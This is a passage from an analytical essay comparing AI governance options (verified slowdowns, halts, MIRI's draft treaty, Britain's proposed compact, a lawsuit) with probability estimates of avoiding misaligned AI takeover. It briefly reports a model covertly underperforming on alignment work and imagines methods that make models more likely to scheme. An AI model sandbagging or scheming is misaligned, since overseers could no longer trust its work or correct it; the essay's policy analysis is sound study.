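The argument treats top-expert AIs as additional workers. The human workforce grows by a percent or two a year, while the number of AIs and robots might double once or twice. Suppose that people produce 100 units a year and AIs produce one, and that AI output quadruples annually:

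| Year | People | AIs | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 3% |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 12% |
| 3 | 100 | 64 | 164 | 41% |
| 4 | 100 | 256 | 356 | 117% |

The AIs hardly affect the total for a year or two, and then they dominate it. The table assumes that an AI can replace a person in any job. If some necessary steps, such as getting planning permission or running a clinical trial, still happened at human speed, they would hold back everything that depended on them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, would reject both the table's assumption and its result.

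The story's dividend is even harder to believe. Alexander reports that it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold increase, while an economy growing by 85% a year would grow only 3.4-fold in two years. The project adjusts its dollar figures for extreme falls in prices and ties the dividend to compute, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, $1.6 million is not a reliable guide to what an ordinary household could spend at today's prices.

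These figures matter to the deal because the promised wealth is meant to make a slowdown acceptable to voters who have lost their jobs. With slower growth, the dividend would win less support, but people would also depend less on the new data centres, so a threat to destroy those centres would be easier to believe.

### What governments have proposed

No government has proposed anything like Plan A. The most prominent intergovernmental initiative of 2026 comes from Britain, which in 2027 takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

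Burnham gave the proposal a name and some content on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warns that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and calls for a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
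3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

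Like Plan A, the guardrails call for human control and openness, but they don't mention chips or limit the pace of AI, so a country could accept all four and keep racing. They would have experts check what companies do, but a slowdown also needs governments to check one another. The first guardrail could be stricter than it looks, though. If nobody can yet show that people could step in and correct a much more powerful AI, a government that took the guardrail literally would have to stop companies from building one.

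Britain has no dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Kokotajlo now recommends that the United States regulate at home first, since China is more likely to take an offer seriously from a country that has already accepted costly limits on its own companies. The argument applies less to Britain, which has no race to give up, but it could still weaken Burnham's case if other countries ask what rules British developers follow.

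The United States and China already have an official dialogue on AI. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use it to draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would not commit either country to slowing down, but it would shorten the wait if they later decided to. The monitoring equipment could take a year or two to get ready, and Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is only two years away.

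## Halts, moratoria and prohibition

The chip counts and inspections that could enforce a slowdown between two countries could also enforce a complete stop. People who prefer a stop think researchers understand alignment too poorly to build more capable AI safely at any speed. The most developed proposals are Plan S in *AI 2040* and a draft treaty from MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit.

### Pause, halt, moratorium, prohibition

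Campaigners and journalists use these words loosely, but the measures end in different ways.

| | Length | Usual scope | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Weeks or months, or until a set date | New training runs | The date arrives, or rivals refuse to join |
| Halt | Open-ended | Training, and often research | A stated condition, such as reliable alignment methods |
| Moratorium | Either of the above | Whatever the authorities suspend | A date, a condition or an official decision |
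| Prohibition | Permanent by default | A class of AI, such as superintelligence | Lawmakers repeal it |

"Moratorium" is the vaguest term because it means an official suspension, which can be a pause or a halt. A proposal can also belong in two rows. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The proposal is a prohibition in legal form, but it is also a halt because it would last only until those conditions were met.

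The scope of a halt is harder to settle than its length. Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government that wants to ban it has to ban weaker systems too, and decide how capable a system must be for the ban to cover it.

### Building the switch before using it

Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development on demand, and then use it to impose a Halt. The switch can appeal to people who don't support a halt. An official who thinks takeover by misaligned AI is science fiction might still want a way to shut down a terrorist group's AI project, or to stop a development that was about to upset the nuclear balance.

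But having the switch might make racing feel safer, because leaders could tell voters they would stop if things got worrying. The two steps may also take too long. MIRI warns that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and if that is right, governments could still be building the switch when a dangerous model arrives.

### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describe what the halt would look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its Executive Council, which could add other powerful states later. The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a run uses:

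- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition has to approve and monitor it.
- Below 10²², anyone may train anything that doesn't involve banned research.

These limits are strict enough to forbid anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using the models they already have, and the treaty makes exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

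Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The threshold makes sense given what 16 chips can do. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 16 of them perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. They would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴.

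Better algorithms would undermine this arrangement, which is why the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, they fall a hundredfold in a little over four years:

3^4.2 ≈ 100

By then, the 16 unmonitored chips could do in two weeks what would once have taken them four years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold on its own.

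The treaty might need only a much weaker research ban if algorithmic progress depends on large experiments. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90% of that progress does. If a halt on large training runs therefore slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual pace, the hundredfold gain would take about 42 years. But such a halt would not protect against an entirely new approach that needs little compute, which MIRI's team also worries about.

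Inspectors can't see whether someone has thought of a new algorithm. Scher and colleagues think enforcing a ban on research is still manageable, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research.

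If a country openly broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the country's AI project by other means. The restrictions would stay until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. Suggested conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project to build it.

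The treaty differs from Plan A mainly in what its drafters believe about alignment. They doubt that early automated researchers could solve it, and fear that AIs capable of solving it would already be too dangerous to use. They also want to find nearly all existing chips, because a hidden stock large enough to train a superintelligence is just as dangerous even if the rest of the world has a thousand times more. They don't expect defensive technology to protect people, since defenders might need years to catch up with a new kind of attack.

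Timing is a growing problem for the draft, which is meant to halt AI development before AI can automate AI research. After that point, governments would have to police how people use existing models as well as what they train. OpenAI already has its automated "research intern", so a treaty signed in 2027 might have to forbid some uses of models that companies are running today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive, and their draft doesn't include them.

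### Plan S

In Plan S, a scenario in *AI 2040*, governments stop frontier AI research worldwide by 2030. A podcast retelling, *AI 2040 Plan S*, explains that existing data centres and AIs keep running, but nobody may train new models or work on better algorithms. The AI Futures Project wrote Plan S in less detail than Plan A and left its ending open, but calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

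Proposed halts differ in length. Lifland, one of *AI 2040*'s six authors, is most sympathetic to a halt of at least three to five years, after which companies would build top-expert AI and then superintelligence, much more slowly than in Plan A. Others want more than 25 years, partly so that people can become more intelligent, for instance through genetic engineering, before they try again. In the discussion below its announcement, the AI Futures Project replied that making the whole population much cleverer would take at least 40 years, and that cleverer people might race faster, since many of the people now racing are already very clever.

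In a more drastic variant raised in the same discussion, governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on, and disperse the engineers. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI could take 10 to 20 years, during which countries might make a new deal. MIRI's draft leaves chips and factories intact to keep the benefits of current AI, and its drafters admit that this could allow a country to break out of the deal quickly.

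The project's objection to destroying the chips is that a secret stock would become more valuable. In Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips are a tiny fraction of the world's total. If countries had destroyed their chip industries, the same stock might let its owner build superintelligence within a few years. The variant's supporter answered that chips wear out after about five years, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would probably bomb a secret data centre if they found one.

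### Where supporters of a halt and a slowdown disagree

Lifland thinks Plan S is much better than racing, sabotage or burning a lead, but he prefers Plan A. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any international deal may well break down within several years.
2. If it does, people will be safer if more capable AIs have been helping with safety research in the meantime.
3. Governments can let AI improve during the deal without losing control of it.
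4. Better AI will probably also make the deal more stable.

He isn't confident of the last claim. He also says that if a breakdown were very unlikely, the two plans would be close in value and the halt might be better, so his preference depends heavily on how long a deal would last.

### How long would a deal last?

Lifland puts the risk of deal decline at 35 to 40% within five years, while stressing how uncertain this is. Decline means that the agreement either dissolves or stops working properly, and he considers these about equally likely. Taking the middle of his range, the deal has a 62.5% chance of lasting five years. If the yearly risk never changes, then

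P(deal lasts t years) = 0.625^(t/5)

A deal of this kind has about a 9% risk of ending each year. At that rate, half of all such deals would end within seven and a half years. The chance of one lasting ten years is 39%, and of lasting 25 years, under 10%.

A constant rate implies that a deal is as fragile in its twentieth year as in its first. A deal could become sturdier, because weak deals fail early and inspectors get better at their work, or more fragile, as algorithms improve, leaders change and memories of the original danger fade. *AI 2040* seems to expect deals to become sturdier. Friedman reports its estimate of the risk over ten years as roughly 48%, whereas a constant rate would give 61%. Combined with Lifland's figure, the 48% estimate implies that the risk falls from 37.5% in the first five years to about 17% in the next five.

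| Chance that the deal lasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 62.5% | 39% | 10% |
| Risk falls to 17% per five years after year five | 62.5% | 52% | 30% |

The chance of a 25-year halt is three times as high in the second row, but that increase rests on two rough guesses about something nobody has tried. Even 30% is a poor chance for a plan that needs decades. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* treats it as almost certain that a halt would collapse within years or decades, and warns that the race might then resume in a worse geopolitical climate.

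A halt can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. One that fails after twelve years has still delayed superintelligence by that long, and a weakened agreement can still slow people down.

### Three precedents

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011 and weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meduza's *The last remaining U.S.-Russia nuclear treaty expires in less than a year* (2025) recounts that Russia later blocked American inspectors and then paused its participation without formally withdrawing. The treaty expired in February 2026. According to Benson (2026) in The Moscow Times, this ended more than half a century of agreements that had largely prevented an unrestrained build-up.

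New START therefore worked properly for about nine years and existed for 15, somewhat longer than Lifland's estimate suggests. Even its end was ambiguous. On the day it expired, Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 2/5/26* (2026) carried one report that the two countries were close to agreeing to keep observing it and another that President Trump would not extend it.

The more important difference between New START and an AI deal is how quickly a race could resume if the agreement collapsed. New START capped weapons that the United States and Russia already had, and either would need years to build many more. If an AI deal collapsed with most chips still in place, companies could start a large training run within weeks.

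The United States withdrew from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in less than three years because an election had changed its government. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance, so better monitoring wouldn't have saved the deal. Friedman argues similarly about Plan A that monitoring can show whether a country has broken its promises but can't give it a reason to keep them once the balance of power shifts. This applies at least as much to a halt, which has to last through more elections.

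Supporters of a halt prefer the example of human cloning. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries ban it, but no worldwide treaty with inspections enforces those bans. This is good evidence that law and disgust can hold back a technology for decades. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a cloned baby wouldn't help a country win a war or a company beat its competitors. The necessary skills also improved despite the bans, because research on animals continued, and Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018.

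The nuclear agreements are more like an AI deal because their members had a military reason to cheat. Neither agreement remained fully effective for ten years. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they don't suggest that Lifland is too pessimistic.

### Would better AI help, and could anyone judge it?

If a deal collapses after three years, Lifland expects that under Plan A, improved AIs would have done a lot of useful alignment research and helped people make better decisions. Researchers would also have studied systems closer to the dangerous kind. Under Plan S, they would have had three more years with old models.

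Critics reply that alignment lacks deep new ideas, while AI is mainly good at other kinds of research. In their view, an AI that could supply those ideas would be too dangerous to rely on. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed partly supports the critics, since a company can't count on help that its AI secretly withholds. But it doesn't show that AI is useless for alignment. Much of the work is running experiments whose results people can check, and Plan A would allow years for checking.

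A halt is also easier to carry out, as Lifland himself says. Its basic rule is not to train new AI until there is very strong agreement that it is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators must keep deciding which new models and methods are safe while companies press for permission to continue, and a single bad approval could be fatal.

One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined how regulating AI algorithms might go. An Indian company publishes a training method that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, busy with complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time they contact India, Europe and two American companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that it makes models more likely to scheme, but by now everyone depends on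 it, and the president has a war to deal with. The participant doubted that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and had more trust in governments' ability to control physical things like chips and factories.

That seems a fair description of how agencies work, and it is a serious problem for Plan A. The halt avoids this problem only while nothing new is up for approval. MIRI's coalition would still have to decide which research was illegal and which medium-sized training runs to permit. When it began to lift the restrictions, somebody would have to judge whether a new model was safe, and the world would then be in a situation very like Plan A.

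The critics also think "no new training" is a clearer line than any capability limit, because everyone can see when someone crosses it, whereas a limit that rises each year would cause an argument each year. They suspect that letting AI get closer to dangerous capabilities would strain the deal, and Davidson's "dry tinder" argument supports them if chips keep accumulating. Lifland guesses the opposite, because better AI could produce technologies that stabilise the deal. Nobody has tested either claim, and which is right may depend on whether monitoring improves faster than the temptation to cheat grows.

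Plan A and Plan S differ less at the beginning. Plan A also opens with a temporary stop to new training, and Plan S, which Lifland prefers, eventually leads to superintelligence too. Under either plan, a president would start by declaring chips, stopping large training runs and letting inspectors in. Governments would choose between the plans when the initial stop was due to end, and by then they would know whether the inspections worked.

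### The case against any halt

People who oppose both plans point first to the benefits a halt would delay. On the earlier rough assumption that superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, each year of delay has to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. A 30-year halt would have to lower it by 22.5 points. The first few years might easily do enough, since researchers would be starting from so little. It is much harder to believe that the thirtieth year would still lower the risk by 0.75 points. Other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war, could also happen during a halt.

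A halt would also give governments new powers. MIRI concedes that they could misuse the centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, but argues that the current course is worse because it may leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

It is less clear whether a halt needs more surveillance than a slowdown. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would let governments read almost everything that people ask AIs to do, in an economy that runs on AI. In reply, the AI Futures Project conceded that only Plan S could plausibly be less worrying on surveillance. Under a halt, AI would be weaker and people would depend on it less, so there would be less to read. But a ban on research requires policing scientists' conversations, which is unnecessary in a slowdown that publishes all research. A halt would therefore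 take more freedom from researchers than a slowdown would, though perhaps less from everyone else.

The other main objection is weak enforcement. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to escape their obligations. It expects AI rules to do little to reduce the rivalry and to hurt the United States more than China. Chinese readers might make a similar complaint about the United States, which withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal.

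Fear of AI doesn't necessarily stop countries from exceeding an agreed limit on its power. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion pointed out that in simple two-player models, each country can gain an advantage by building AI slightly more powerful than the limit allows. If both become more afraid, they will agree on a lower limit, but each will still be tempted to exceed it. The temptation disappears only if a government fears its own AI more than it fears the other country.

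MIRI's team argues that a halt wouldn't need every country to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter or detect projects in smaller countries. This is persuasive for countries that can't make their own chips, but it doesn't help much if the United States or China cheats, because those two would run the coalition.

### A halt by court order

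On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could one day destroy humanity.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog report, the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims when the report appeared the next day. It would be remarkable for a state judge to stop an entire industry under a law about business practices, particularly while Congress is considering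 what to do. Swenson notes that Democrats had just regained control of Congress and were stressing the need to regulate AI.

An injunction would carry penalties, unlike the voluntary pauses of 2026, but it would bind only the five companies. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. Diplomats would have that long to get China to stop as well.

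## Comparing the options with numbers

A president choosing between racing, slowing down and halting would want to know how likely each course is to end well. Nobody can measure this, but some of the people who mapped these options have written down their guesses. The fullest set is in "Comparing Possible Plans", Eli Lifland's supplement to *AI 2040*. Hamamoto (2026) reports the figures as of October in *What Is AI 2040?*.

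### Lifland's estimates

The letters are those of *AI 2040*.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | About 2 years with cyberattacks only, 3 with physical strikes | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
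| C: a company spends its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland's own figures are medians across better and worse ways of carrying out each plan, and they assume that somebody attempts it from early 2029. The last column gives the range of answers from five of the scenario's six authors. The 42% is easy to misread, and Hamamoto had to correct an earlier version of the article that did so. It is the chance of a great future if governments try Plan A, which the authors think they probably won't. (The 5 to 20% that Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours was for Plan A "or something like it", a broader event.)

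The biggest gap in the table is the missing row for Plan S, which the AI Futures Project thinks might be better than Plan A.

Takeoff length only partly explains the ranking. Plan C's takeoff is about five weeks longer than Plan D's, yet Lifland puts its chance of avoiding takeover 15 percentage points higher. Going from Plan C+ to Plan A adds four and a half years and raises the chance by 27 points. He presumably thinks that a few weeks at the right moment matter a great deal, or that a company willing to delay that long would also be more careful in other ways.

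Extra research seems to have steeply diminishing returns too. Lifland expects safety researchers to use about 500,000 H100-equivalent-years of compute under Plan D and 100 billion under Plan A, 200,000 times as much. The odds of avoiding takeover go from 3 to 1 against to about 2.6 to 1 in favour, roughly an eightfold improvement. If compute were the only difference between the plans, each tenfold increase would multiply the odds by only about 1.5. Much of the remaining risk under Plan A presumably comes from things that more research can't fix, such as a regulator approving the wrong model.

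Combining the columns gives a rough overall forecast. At the midpoints of the authors' ranges, the five plans account for 89.5% of the probability. Weighted by those midpoints, Lifland's estimates give about a 39% chance of avoiding takeover.

### How far the authors disagree

Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover in a race at 90%, and Greenblatt puts it at 45%. For the Plan C story, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. All six wrote the same document and know one another's arguments, so outsiders would probably disagree even more.

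Their estimates for Plan A are much closer together, ranging from a 70 to 81% chance of avoiding takeover. Even Greenblatt, the most optimistic about racing under Plan D, gives it a lower chance of avoiding takeover than any of the five gives Plan A. All five consider Plan D the most likely course, at 50% for Larsen, 30% each for Kokotajlo and Dean, 28% for Greenblatt and 25% for Lifland.

Small changes in the question can change one person's answer by several percentage points. Lifland puts the risk of takeover at about 50% for the Plan C story but 60% across all the ways Plan C might go. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox a figure of roughly 15% for total catastrophe under Plan A, but the range in the supplement implies that no author puts the risk of takeover alone below 19%.

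Greenblatt (2025) estimated takeover risks from 7% under that scheme's Plan A to 75% under its Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Both versions of Plan A involve about ten years of international cooperation, yet the 2026 estimate of the risk is at least two and a half times as high. This is more likely because the 2025 figure assumed strong political will, while the later ones allow for governments carrying out the plan badly, than because Greenblatt became more pessimistic.

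Guesses like these can support a ranking if the gap is large and everyone agrees on its direction, as with Plans A and D. They are weak evidence for ranking plans only five points apart, such as B and C+, because rewording a question can change an answer by more than that. Lifland is similarly "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

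There are two reasons to discount even that conclusion somewhat. The six people giving the estimates are colleagues who designed Plan A, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters. They have also studied Plan A in far more depth than its rivals, and Larsen notes that a plan nobody has worked through is more likely to have unnoticed difficulties or contradictions. This could make Plan A look worse than it should, because its flaws are better known, or better, because its designers have had time to fix them.

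### What one percentage point is worth

A campaigner or funder can't choose a plan for the world, but might make one slightly more likely. The benefit is the probability moved from one plan to another, multiplied by the difference in their chances of avoiding takeover. For example, moving one percentage point from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.01 × (72 − 25) = 0.47 percentage points.

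| One point moved from Plan D to | Gain in avoided takeover | Gain in great futures |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Plan B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Plan C+ | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Plan C | 0.15 | 0.10 |

On Lifland's figures, moving a percentage point of probability to Plan A is worth about three times as much as moving one to Plan C (0.47 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 3.1). Working towards Plan C is therefore better only if the same effort moves more than about three times as much probability. It might, because persuading one company is easier than persuading two governments. But the fact that Plan C is more likely than Plan A doesn't show that its probability is easier to raise. A company may already have decided what to do, while a treaty could depend on a few undecided officials.

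Kokotajlo's estimates support the factor of three, giving a ratio of three or slightly more, but Greenblatt's give a ratio of about one at most. Greenblatt estimates a gain of at most 26 points for going from Plan D to Plan A and about 25 for going from Plan D to Plan C. The Plan C figure is for the plan as it unfolds in the story, though, and Lifland's estimates suggest that the average attempt would do about ten points worse. With that correction, the ratio could be as high as 1.7. A funder who thinks a company is twice as easy to move as a treaty should therefore support work on Plan C if they trust Greenblatt's estimates, but not if they trust Lifland's.

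The gain also depends on which plan loses probability. If a push for an international deal mostly drew support away from domestic regulation, each point would move from Plan C+ to Plan A and gain only 0.27. But a failed push may still do some good. Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Plan A holds up reasonably well if implemented partially or less well, because verification and strong transparency provide much of the benefit by themselves. Suppose a campaign for a deal moves one point from Plan D to Plan A, and two more from Plan D to Plan C+ because Congress passes a law while the talks stall. The gain is 0.47 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.87 points, as much as moving nearly six points from Plan D to Plan C.

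Making a bad plan safer can be worth as much as making a good plan likelier. At the midpoint of the authors' odds, Plan D has a 37.5% chance of happening. If safety researchers inside the racing companies raised its chance of avoiding takeover from 25% to 30%, the overall chance would rise by

0.375 × 5 ≈ 1.9 points.

Matching that would require moving four percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, a large shift for a plan that the authors think has a 3 to 15% chance. People who think racing is a terrible idea still have good reason to work on making the race less dangerous.

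### If alignment is easier or harder than expected

Lifland's estimates average over worlds in which alignment is easy and worlds in which it is nearly impossible. One way to separate these is to assume that every plan works in any world where a weaker plan would have worked. The table of estimates then turns into a distribution of how hard the problem is:

| Share of possible worlds | Plans that avoid takeover |
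|---|---|
| 25% | All five |
| 15% | All but D |
| 5% | A, B and C+ |
| 5% | A and B |
| 22% | Only A |
| 28% | None of the five |

The choice between Plans A and D matters in 47% of these worlds. In the easiest quarter, everyone survives either way, and racing is better because the benefits arrive sooner. In the hardest 28%, a ten-year slowdown isn't enough, and if anything works, it is probably a long halt.

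Suppose research then ruled out the easiest quarter, perhaps by showing that models trained in a hurry reliably learn to hide their goals. Plan D's chance of avoiding takeover would fall from 25% to zero, Plan C's from 40% to 20%, and Plan A's from 72% to 63%. Bad news about alignment makes every plan look worse, but it lowers Plan A's chances much less than those of the faster plans.

Greater optimism about alignment doesn't change the factor of three. If someone gives the easiest row 80% instead of 25%, and shrinks the other rows in proportion, Plan D rises to 80%, Plan C to 84% and Plan A to about 92.5%. Each shift of probability between plans is then worth much less, but Plan A still gains about three times as much over Plan D as Plan C does. An optimist and a pessimist about alignment could therefore agree on how to divide a budget between Plans A and C, even if they disagree about whether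 there should be one.

In the model, plans fail only because alignment is too hard for them. In practice, a treaty could also fail in a world where alignment is easy, if inspectors botched their work or one government attacked the other.

Nate Soares of MIRI would put nearly all the weight on the bottom row. He told Mowshowitz's readers that people using AI to help with alignment would probably converge on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He still doesn't think attempting Plan A looks completely fatal, because it could produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S, and on this view that chance accounts for most of Plan A's value.

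The journalist Timothy B. Lee would reject the whole table. He doesn't believe superintelligence implies anything close to omnipotence, so he thinks the takeover that all five plans try to avoid is implausible. Mowshowitz disagrees, but accepts that someone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. On that view, a slowdown would have large downsides and almost no benefits.

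### If the deal breaks down

Setting the 48% risk of deal decline within ten years, which Friedman reports, beside Lifland's 72% shows what Lifland must believe about failed deals. Even if every lasting deal avoided takeover, the failed ones would have to avoid it with probability y, where

0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × y = 0.72

and so y ≈ 42%. If some lasting deals end badly too, y has to be higher still. Lifland must therefore expect a world whose deal has failed to be a good deal safer than one that raced from the start, at 25%. That could be right, since the deal would have allowed several years of published alignment research, and an impaired deal may still slow people down.

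Writing for Forethought, Davidson disputes this assumption with his dry tinder argument, which holds that the extra chips could make a failed deal worse than no deal. If lasting deals avoid takeover 90% of the time and failed ones only 10%, Plan A's total falls to about 52%, barely ahead of Plan B. Plan A still seems better than domestic regulation, but it loses most of its large margin.

The comparison with a halt is more delicate. Suppose, for illustration, that if the agreement lasts, a halt avoids takeover 95% of the time and a slowdown 85%, because regulators under a slowdown have more chances to approve something unsafe. If the agreement breaks down, the figures are 35% for the halt and 50% for the slowdown, which has more safety research behind it. With a probability q that the agreement lasts, the two plans avoid takeover in

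Plan A: 50 + 35q per cent
Plan S: 35 + 60q per cent

of cases. They are equal at q = 60%. Below that the slowdown is better, and above it the halt is. The project's figure of 48% for decline within ten years implies q = 52%, which is close enough to the threshold that nobody should feel sure which plan wins. If Davidson is right, and the extra chips make a failed slowdown no safer than a failed halt, the halt is better at every q.

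### War, tyranny and lost time

People want more than to avoid takeover. Dividing the "great future" column by the one before it gives Lifland's implied probability that things go very well if humanity keeps control of its AI. That probability is 58% under Plan A, 50 to 56% under Plans B, C+ and C, and 40% under Plan D. The other cases in which humanity keeps control presumably include dictatorship and ruinous wars. Of Plan A's 32-point advantage over Plan D in great futures, about 19 points come from avoiding takeover more often and 13 from better outcomes when humanity keeps control.

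The ranking of Plan B (sabotage) depends on which outcomes are counted. It has a chance of takeover five percentage points lower than Plan C+ (domestic regulation), but the same chance of a great future. It should rank lower if the comparison also counts the casualties of a war from which humanity eventually recovers. If a catastrophic war is as bad as takeover, Plan B loses its advantage once it makes such a war more than five points likelier than Plan C+ does. If a war is only a tenth as bad, the difference would have to be more than fifty points.

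Barnett and Scher of MIRI avoid this kind of arithmetic by rating each danger separately. They rate their halt at least as well as the other courses on every danger, so it ranks safest however a reader weighs the dangers. The order of the other courses depends on how much a reader minds war compared with misuse and loss of control. The ratings also don't measure how much safer one course is than another, which a reader would need to know to decide whether a halt is worth its difficulty.

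How much one government minds the other's victory also affects whether a deal can hold. Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to lead, whether both race or both slow down. Each values its own success at 1, its rival's success at w and takeover at 0. If both slow down, each expects 0.72 × (1 + w) ÷ 2. If one cheats while the other keeps its word, the cheater is certain to lead, with perhaps the 40% chance of avoiding takeover that Lifland gives Plan C, so it expects 0.40. Keeping the deal is better for both if

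0.36 × (1 + w) > 0.40, or w > 0.11.

A government would cheat whenever it could if it valued a future led by its rival at less than about a ninth of one led by itself (w below about 0.11). With a higher w, it would keep the deal, provided it trusted the other side to do the same. But if the other side is already racing, slowing down alone is worth 0.40 × w and racing is worth 0.25 × (1 + w) ÷ 2, so racing is better whenever w is below about 0.45. Two governments with a w between 0.11 and 0.45 could therefore both prefer the deal and still end up in a race.

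Delay has costs as well. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, examines them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people who already exist and sets future generations aside. In his view, developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise prove fatal, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. (Kokotajlo does compare even Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.)

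In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it then raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

This looks like a strong argument for racing, but it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Plan A would build it ten years later. At 60 million deaths a year, about 7.5% of the people now alive would die while they waited. If takeover kills everyone, Lifland's figures give:

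| Course | Expected years of life per person |
|---|---|
| Race | 0.25 × 1,400 = 350 |
| Plan A, ten years later | 0.925 × 0.72 × 1,400 ≈ 930 |
| Never build it | 40 |

If Lifland is roughly right, even someone who cares only about people alive today should prefer the slowdown. Racing is better on this measure only for people who are very confident about alignment, putting about 89% on the easiest row in the model of possible worlds above. But this is an average across people whose interests conflict. A person with five years to live has a one in four chance of rescue under the race and almost none under Plan A.

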